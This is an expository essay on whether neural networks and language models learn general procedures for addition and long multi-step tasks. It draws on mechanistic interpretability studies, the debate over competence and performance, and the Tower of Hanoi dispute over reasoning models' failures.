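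A network can therefore have a rule for modular addition that covers the entire task but doesn't extend to numbers beyond the training range. Rotation would work for any angle, but the network looks up each number's angle in a table, and a new number would have no entry.

Testing a network on every pair of inputs also doesn't show which procedure it uses. Some transformers learn modular addition by a different method, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm in 2023. Both kinds of network give the same answer for every pair, so only their internal values can distinguish them.

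### How language models add two-digit numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three open language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. In each model, the internal values for a number *a* are close to a weighted combination of nine quantities. One is *a* itself, and the others are cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each *T* gives a circle that repeats every *T* numbers, so a number's position on the circle for 10 gives its last digit. The researchers call the whole pattern a helix, the shape made by combining a circle with a straight line.

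In GPT-J, attention heads in the middle layers bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The next few layers produce a helix for the sum, and the final layers turn it into an answer.

Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, reports in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that one layer of Llama 3.1 8B does the same calculation for days and months. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It adds using circles, each of which gives the sum's remainder after division by a different number. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 on the circle for 2, and 4 on the circles for 5 and 10. We would expect several tasks to share a routine for adding, but not a table of sums. Goodfire could change the model's answer by moving the circles, but only after enlarging them to many times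 their natural size, and it calls its account incomplete.

These circles limit the method because all four return to their starting points after 100. This puts 17 and 117 in the same place on every circle, so only the straight-line part can separate them, and that part is too imprecise to do much more. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers using only a line fitted to GPT-J's internal values, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

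GPT-J's internal values change abruptly at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. Above 361 it starts to split numbers into several tokens, and Llama does so above 999. To add split numbers, the model has to line up the pieces and carry between them. The helix could add one piece, as the table of 200 cases adds one column, but the two-digit experiments can't show whether the model uses it repeatedly in the right order.

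### Rough size and last digit

When GPT-J gave a wrong number inside the range, the number was too low by exactly 10 in 45.7% of cases and too high by exactly 10 in 27.9%. If lost carries caused the low answers, those answers should be most common when the units digits sum to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of this. They infer that the error arises after the model calculates the sum, when it converts the result into an answer. The null result only weakly supports this, but they also found that the model's final scores for possible answers tend to rise and fall every ten numbers, so an answer 10 away from the right one also scores highly.

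In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found a similar division of labour. One path estimates that the answer is about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes part of the second path as a lookup table, in which one component responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. GPT-J typically gets the last digit right but misses the answer by 10. A method like this would make that mistake if its estimate were slightly too rough.

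Longer numbers would affect the two paths differently. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, so a table of 100 pairs is enough at any length. The estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum, because possible answers with the same last digit are 10 apart. That allows an error of 5% for a sum near 100 but only 0.005% for a sum near 100,000, and each further digit requires ten times the precision. A model that relied on this method alone would become too imprecise within a few digits.

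That would be a resource limit, but nobody would choose that method for long numbers, since column addition needs no more precision for the hundredth digit than for the first. A model that writes a long answer in several tokens must also be doing something besides estimating the total. Anthropic says that its method for studying the model reveals only part of what happens inside it.

It is also unclear how far the helix account extends to other models. It fits Llama's calculation of the sum less well than GPT-J's, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of separate heuristics rather than a definite algorithm.

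### Two ways to find the same item

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, tested their mechanisms outside the training range. Their task has two lists. The first gives each shape a colour, as in "red circle, green triangle", and the second gives each shape an item, as in "the triangle is item B, the circle is item A". When asked about red, the network should answer "item A". The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on text with at most eight objects. They were perfect within that limit but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer lists of up to 32 objects.

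The researchers then trained the networks on a version with pictures in place of the first list, and afterwards on text again, still with no more than eight objects. Average accuracy on the longer text lists was now 69.5%.

To identify the mechanisms, the researchers built pairs of inputs for which matching by place and matching by content would give different answers, and copied internal values from one input into the other. They also blocked attention between particular tokens. The text-only networks matched places. The token for "red" picked up red's place in the first list, and each item separately picked up the place of its shape in that list. The network then chose the item with the matching place, without representing "red circle" as a pair. In the networks that had trained on pictures, the shape's token picked up the colour itself. Some of these networks then found the item by its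 colour and others by its shape, but neither kind relied on places.

Matching places is a correct method for a list of any length, so the text-only networks were not simply storing answers, but they had never needed a ninth place. In one control experiment, the researchers put 100 tokens that the networks couldn't attend to between neighbouring pairs in the first list. This gave the networks practice with much later positions without adding objects. Accuracy on longer lists rose to 57.5%, although the networks still mostly matched places.

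The benefit of the pictures is less certain than the headline figures suggest. The picture-trained networks had already had this practice with later positions, so 57.5% is a fairer baseline than 37.2%. The remaining gap of 12 points is suggestive but not conclusive, because the averages have standard errors of 6.8 and 3.3 points. These networks had also practised naming the shape that goes with a given colour, in text, before they saw any pictures, which directly rewards linking colours to shapes and could have encouraged the new mechanism by itself. The evidence that the two groups of networks used different mechanisms is stronger than the evidence that pictures caused the difference.

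Further practice with later positions raised the picture-trained networks' accuracy on long lists to 83.6% without changing their main mechanism. A memory aid should have roughly this effect on a system that already has a rule for matching content. The networks still failed on about one long list in six, so a mechanism that doesn't rely on position doesn't make a network reliable at every length.

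Large models seem to use both mechanisms. Buzeta and colleagues compared three generations of Qwen models with versions also trained on images. The image-trained version relied more on content in every generation, and the difference was largest for Qwen3, whose image-trained version scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, compared with 62.6% for the original. If two mechanisms in one network lead to different answers, the worse one may determine the output. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf treat such interference as a limit on performance.

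### Finding the part that fails

Mechanistic evidence can show whether the failure is in the part that computes the answer or the part that supplies its inputs. A direct test would take a sum that is too long for the network and patch in the internal values for the correct digits and carry. If the network then produced the right digit, the part that adds would still work at that length. Quirke and colleagues ran this kind of test inside the training range, where changing only the deciding carry changed exactly the answer digits that depended on it. None of these studies of addition ran it on numbers longer than those in training.

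If the part that feeds the mechanism is at fault, it still matters how it fails. Diluted attention is a shortage of a resource, but in the shift task the head with absolute positions had no clear target on long inputs, so it had no general way to find the token. An adder that can locate the right digits only in six-digit numbers also lacks part of the procedure, even if it can add any digits it finds.

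These conclusions depend on how much of the network's behaviour the described circuit explains. Researchers measure this by keeping only the circuit and removing the rest of the network, or by replacing the network's internal values with values from their formula.

| Network | What the researchers kept or replaced | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Five-digit adder, Quirke and colleagues | Kept 48 of 152 components and set the rest to average values | 94% of the original accuracy |
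| Five-digit adder, Quirke and colleagues | Kept the same 48 and gave the rest values from other sums | 62% of the original accuracy |
| GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark | Used the helix formula for one of the two numbers | About 86% of the effect of the real values |
| GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark | Kept 20 of 448 attention heads | 84% of the effect of all the heads |
| GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark | Used a formula for the inputs to the most important neurons | About 75% of the performance with the real inputs |

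The first figure is impressive because 48 randomly chosen components preserved no accuracy. But every figure in the table comes from sums inside the training range, and a component that contributes little there could matter much more on longer numbers.

Ablation can also miss components that have backups. In a network that both added and subtracted six-digit numbers, the circuit Quirke and colleagues first identified preserved at most half of the accuracy on subtraction. Restoring about ten attention heads brought accuracy back to at least 94%. The researchers had overlooked these heads because disabling any one of them had almost no effect. The test of deleting one rule at a time has the same problem.

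The largest gap in the account of GPT-J is at the central step, where the model turns the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark know which layers do this, but not how. They suspect that the layers use trigonometric identities, which hold for every angle. But a large set of learned responses to particular combinations of numbers could produce the same helix for sums up to 198, and it would provide no way to compute any others.

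## Does a language model that fails on long problems still have the procedure?

Researchers have traced mechanisms in small networks and on short sums. For a large model that works through hundreds of steps, they usually have only its output. When the output is wrong, they have to decide whether the model lacks the procedure or has it and failed to carry it out. Some doubt that a language model ever has a procedure that it fails to carry out.

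### Is there a gap between competence and performance?

*Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) argues that language models have no gap between competence and performance. People misread nested sentences because they run short of memory or attention, and they often succeed with more time. Katzir holds that a language model's behaviour "directly reflects" its competence, so a wrong answer always means faulty knowledge. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, couldn't work out who did what in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang", and it gave the same answer when Katzir told it to think a bit longer. GPT-4 generally parses such sentences correctly, which on this view means only that its competence is better.

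Asking GPT-3.5 to think longer didn't fairly test whether a memory aid would help. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and GPT-3.5 restated its conclusion without writing out any intermediate steps, so the request gave it almost no extra computation. A person who had to answer at once wouldn't benefit from being told to think longer either.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found a gap between the probabilities a language model computes and the answers it gives when prompted. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Researchers can read these probabilities directly, for instance by comparing "is" with "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or they can show the model the same words and ask which word is most likely to come next. Hu and Levy tried both methods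 with six models on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. Direct measurement nearly always gave better results, and the less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less the answers matched the probabilities. They suggest treating the probabilities as a model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

Their results show that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical distinction. The proposal is less useful for long problems. When a model adds two 20-digit numbers, it picks each digit of the answer according to its probabilities, so a wrong digit usually means that the probabilities were wrong too. The probabilities are also products of the network's procedure, so they still measure performance, though more sensitively than answers do. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, likewise doubts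 that better measurement captures the linguists' distinction between competence and performance. Millière finds a closer match in networks where several mechanisms compete to control the output, because such a network can contain a mechanism that its answers don't always reflect.

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare infants or animals with human adults. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so poor hand control explains the dropping better than ignorance does. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) recommends the psychologists' solution, which is to equalize the constraints before comparing performance. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put machine limits on people, or adapt the task to each.

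### Three causes of failure despite competence

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe three ways a model can fail at something it has the competence to do. The task may require another ability besides the one under test. For example, a question about grammar tests the ability to answer such questions as well as knowledge of grammar. The model may have too little computation available to produce its answer. Or one mechanism may interfere with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues found such interference in a network that was learning modular addition. The network had already formed a general method, but answers it had memorized earlier kept causing errors on new pairs until further training removed the memorized answers.

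A shortage of computation is the easiest of these to test, because a looped network can take more steps without changing its weights. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a looped language model in 2025. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it handled a sentence in which someone putting glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. After a few loops the model favoured "jars", and after more loops it favoured "glow sticks". Its scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with the number of loops. Adding loops is close to a pure memory-aid test, and the results contradict Katzir's claim that more time and resources don't help a language model, but they don't show that the model has a procedure it could repeat hundreds of times.

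To separate these causes from a lack of competence, Millière and Rathkopf ask where in the system the failure arises. A failure counts against competence if it arises in the parts that explain the model's successes, but not if it arises elsewhere. This test works well for interference but seems too strict for resource limits. A person's memory contributes to every sum they do correctly in their head, yet nobody concludes from a forgotten digit that they don't know how to add. Diluted attention likewise doesn't show that a model lacks competence, even though the model needs attention for every right answer.

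### Does the distinction excuse every failure?

If defenders of a model's competence could blame any failure on memory, attention or the wording of the question, nothing would count as evidence against it. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) propose that a failure should still lower our confidence that a model has a capacity, unless another explanation consistent with the capacity is at least as good. Their example is a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens instead of ten letters, so the error may come from its input rather than an inability to count.

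If tokenization explains why a model miscounts letters, the same model should count correctly when each letter arrives as a separate token. If it still miscounts, the explanation is wrong. A similar test applies to a dispute about letter puzzles, which change one string of letters into another and ask for the same change to a new string. Models did as well as people on these puzzles, but worse when the alphabet was in a scrambled order. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a program interpreter. Giving the models such a tool tests this explanation.

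The distinction between competence and performance need not excuse every failure, because researchers can sometimes remove the supposed obstacle and test again. Firestone describes a case in which the failure remained. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to English. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack linguistic competence.

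We should apply the same standard to human failures. Millière warns against ignoring people's slips when judging what they know, but expecting near-perfect scores from a model.

### Nested sentences with and without examples

In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at making a verb agree with a distant subject in sentences with embedded clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the conditions had been unequal. Millière and Rathkopf report that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no context. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models matched or outperformed the people, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

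The original difference is therefore poor evidence that people have a rule that models lack. The models' later success is harder to interpret. Hu and Levy note that a model can learn from examples in its prompt, and human readers in Craun and Freedle's experiment also improved greatly after seeing specially structured sentences. Still, a few examples seem unlikely to teach agreement across nested clauses to a network that has no way to track it. More plausibly, they show the model which task to do. A mechanism that works only up to some fixed depth could also have passed the test.

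The opposite experiment takes memory away. Hu and Levy cite 2022 work in which Michael Hahn and colleagues degraded a language model's record of the preceding words and reproduced human behaviour on complex nested sentences. We'd expect this result if people had something like the model's ability but a worse memory, although similar errors don't prove that people and the model use the same procedure.

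### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about long problems concerns a puzzle with a very short algorithm. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. The same procedure works for any number of disks, but each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks need 1,023.

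In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long working before answering. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, among others, with 25 attempts at each size. A program checked each move and accepted any legal route to the goal. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight, and DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 18.2% with eight disks to about zero with nine. Each model also began to write less working as the puzzles approached the size at which it failed, although it had room for more. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

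### What small errors do to long answers

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, regardless of earlier moves, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of getting *t* moves right in a row is *p*ᵗ. At 99.9% per move, the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. For 15 disks, which need 32,767 moves, it is about 6 in a thousand trillion.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at ten per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move | Chance of success at 99.3% per move |
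|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 17% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 60% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.08% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% | Almost none |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost none | Almost none |

DeepSeek-R1's score with eight disks is close to what a model with 99.3% accuracy per move would get. With nine disks, such a model would have about an even chance of failing all 25 attempts. A constant error rate per move can therefore look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. The collapse doesn't show that the model lacked a rule for larger puzzles.

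The position of the errors fits this account less well. If slips were equally likely at every move, the first should come at about the same point in all the longer puzzles. Claude's first error typically came after about 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. There were few attempts at each size, so some of the difference may be chance, but the rate of slips probably rose with the number of disks. This may be because 12 disks are harder to keep track of than 10, or because the model switched to a less careful method.

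The researchers also ran DeepSeek-R1 at *temperature zero*, where a model always takes the likeliest token instead of drawing one at random. It still failed with eight disks, so they inferred that random draws were not the main cause of the collapse. But there is only one eight-disk puzzle, and at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer to it every time. The test therefore amounts to a single attempt at a puzzle that the model already failed more than four times in five with random draws.

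### Output limits and an unsolvable puzzle

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the failures came mainly from the design of the tests. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks fits within the 64,000 tokens that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write, but a solution for 13 doesn't. Failures above 12 disks therefore result from the token limit and can't show whether a model has the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from their revised version.

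Lack of room can't explain the failures at eight, nine or ten disks, where the list of moves takes up only a small part of the limit. Lawsen suggests that models stop early even when they have room, and cites an output that broke off with a remark that the pattern continues. That could explain some incomplete lists, but not lists that contain a wrong move. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after 40 or 50 moves, about a fifth of the way through.

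Lawsen's other objection is to the scoring of a river-crossing puzzle. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the original test counted every attempt as a failure. The revised test includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs.

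Even on solvable river-crossing puzzles, the models failed with just three pairs, where the solution has only 11 crossings, and they often went wrong by the fourth crossing. A rate of slips that allows 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi can't explain such early errors, and an 11-step answer doesn't strain any output limit. Of all the failures in the study, this one most suggests a missing procedure. Shojaee and colleagues think the models may have seen few examples of the puzzle in training. The puzzle also requires searching among possible crossings, whereas a simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi.

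### When the prompt includes the algorithm

In another trial, Shojaee and colleagues put the recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They took this as evidence that the models have trouble both finding a solution and following logical steps.

This trial reverses Miller and Chomsky's memory-aid test by adding instruction but no memory. If the models had simply lacked the rule, the instruction should have helped. It didn't, so either they already had the rule or they couldn't use it even when it was in the prompt. The first explanation is more likely, since they solved small puzzles and made dozens of correct moves in large ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the models had the right plan but failed to execute it.

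The algorithm in the prompt was also demanding. It solves a smaller puzzle, moves one disk and then solves another smaller puzzle, so each puzzle sits inside a larger one with more to do afterwards. This self-embedding goes ten levels deep with ten disks, and a solver has to remember its place at every level as well as the position of every disk. A simpler rule is to alternate between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The solver then has to track only the current position and which kind of move comes next. Giving some models the recursive algorithm and others the simpler rule would have shown how much of the difficulty came from memory.

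Shojaee and colleagues also found no improvement with a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, but the algorithm there was a search that tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends. Following it takes a lot of exploration, so this result is weak evidence about whether a model can carry out a known series of steps.

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models can state a general rule, but not that they use it when they list the moves themselves. The same program works for three disks and for 15, so adding disks doesn't make the task harder, and the standard program is probably in the models' training data.

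### Why accuracy falls along the way

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models they tested were nearly perfect at the first step. But when the models had to answer without writing out their working, even the best model's chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. That model was Qwen3-32B.

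The formula for compounding errors can also be solved for the number of steps. A model with constant accuracy *p* per step has a probability *s* of completing about ln *s* / ln *p* steps without a mistake. For a 50% chance, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Two models with almost equal accuracy on single steps can therefore differ by a factor of ten in the length of task they can finish.

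If Qwen3-32B's accuracy had been constant, its result would require that accuracy to be about 95.5% or less, well below its accuracy at the first step, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way. The researchers also measured this fall directly. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written. When all of those answers were correct, models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the longer input made the task harder. When some of the answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, and it fell more as the number of errors rose.

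Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest that because models learn to predict likely continuations of a text, a text full of errors makes further errors more likely. This is closer to interference, in which a habit of continuing the pattern competes with the rule for adding. A shortage of memory wouldn't explain it, because a correct record takes up as much space as a faulty one. Larger models still showed the effect, but reasoning models did not.

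Writing out the working also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without it. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, did more than 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet did 432, and GPT-5 did more than 2,100. These figures are from 2025, and by the same formula, even a modest improvement in accuracy per step since then would have raised them considerably.

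### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the language model proposed only one move. The prompt contained the strategy and the current position of the disks, so it stayed about the same length throughout and did not accumulate mistakes for the model to imitate. The system chose each move by a vote among several calls, which corrected occasional errors. Without any correction, an even chance of finishing would require an error rate below one in 1.5 million moves.

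The strategy in the prompt works for any even number of disks, and it is the one models most often suggest when they aren't given one. This suggests that models fail with eight or nine disks because they lose track of a long solution, not because they can't choose a move from a given position. If so, the failures come mainly from slips that compound, and the slip rate rises as the record gets longer.

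The result doesn't show that the language model alone has a procedure for a million moves, because an ordinary program stored the position and called the model again after each move. The model did the same job as the table of 200 cases in column addition, and the general algorithm belonged to the whole system.

### Written steps, notes and programs as memory aids

Chain of thought is the closest thing a language model has to blank paper, because it adds memory and steps without changing the weights. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which the same reasoning model did better on hard mathematics and science problems when it could write more before answering. Such an improvement is good evidence that the shorter limit had hidden some of the model's competence. But DeepSeek-R1 had extra training in written reasoning that DeepSeek-V3 lacked, so comparing the two mixes the effect of that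 training with the effect of added memory.

Written working can also hurt a model's performance in ways that paper doesn't hurt a person's, because it can dilute the model's attention and any mistakes in it can encourage more. A model's failure despite plenty of written working is therefore weaker evidence of a missing rule than the same failure by a person with pencil and paper.

Many current systems also have stored notes and other tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the language model from its *harness*, the program that calls the model, manages its memory and runs its tools. It compares stored notes to a person's notebook, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 can be part of that person's thinking. On this view, a model with notes may have a capacity that the model alone lacks.

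Notes about the position of the disks add only memory, however, while a program interpreter can also supply a procedure. In the programming language Python, the plus sign already uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic for whole numbers, so a model can get a 100-digit sum right by writing *a* + *b*, without having a rule for carrying. A correct sum obtained this way would not show that the model has the rule. If the model instead wrote a program that works through the digits and passes on each carry, that would at least show that it can state the rule.

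Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools for a similar reason. They compare their tests to a calculus exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. Excluding tools is reasonable if the question is what the model can do alone. But the same argument wouldn't justify forbidding written steps, because a student who isn't allowed to use software still gets paper.

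### Failures on short problems

Some failures have little to do with length. Van Duijn and colleagues report a test by Thomas McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 had to decode sentences written in a simple code. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so a model that only applied the rule should do equally well on both. Either GPT-4 had the rule and its bias toward likely text interfered, or it had only part of the rule and guessed the rest. Reasoning models do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is. This fits the interference explanation, since writing out the steps would help a model apply the rule without removing its bias.

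Failure at base 9 arithmetic is stronger evidence that a model's procedure isn't general. Column addition works the same way in base 9, except that a column carries at 9 instead of 10. The number of steps and the amount to remember hardly change, yet Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that language models did far worse on such variations of familiar tasks. The models may have learned a table of digit sums for base 10 without learning how to work out a new one. People also know those sums by heart and would be slow at first in base 9, but they can work out each new sum by counting.
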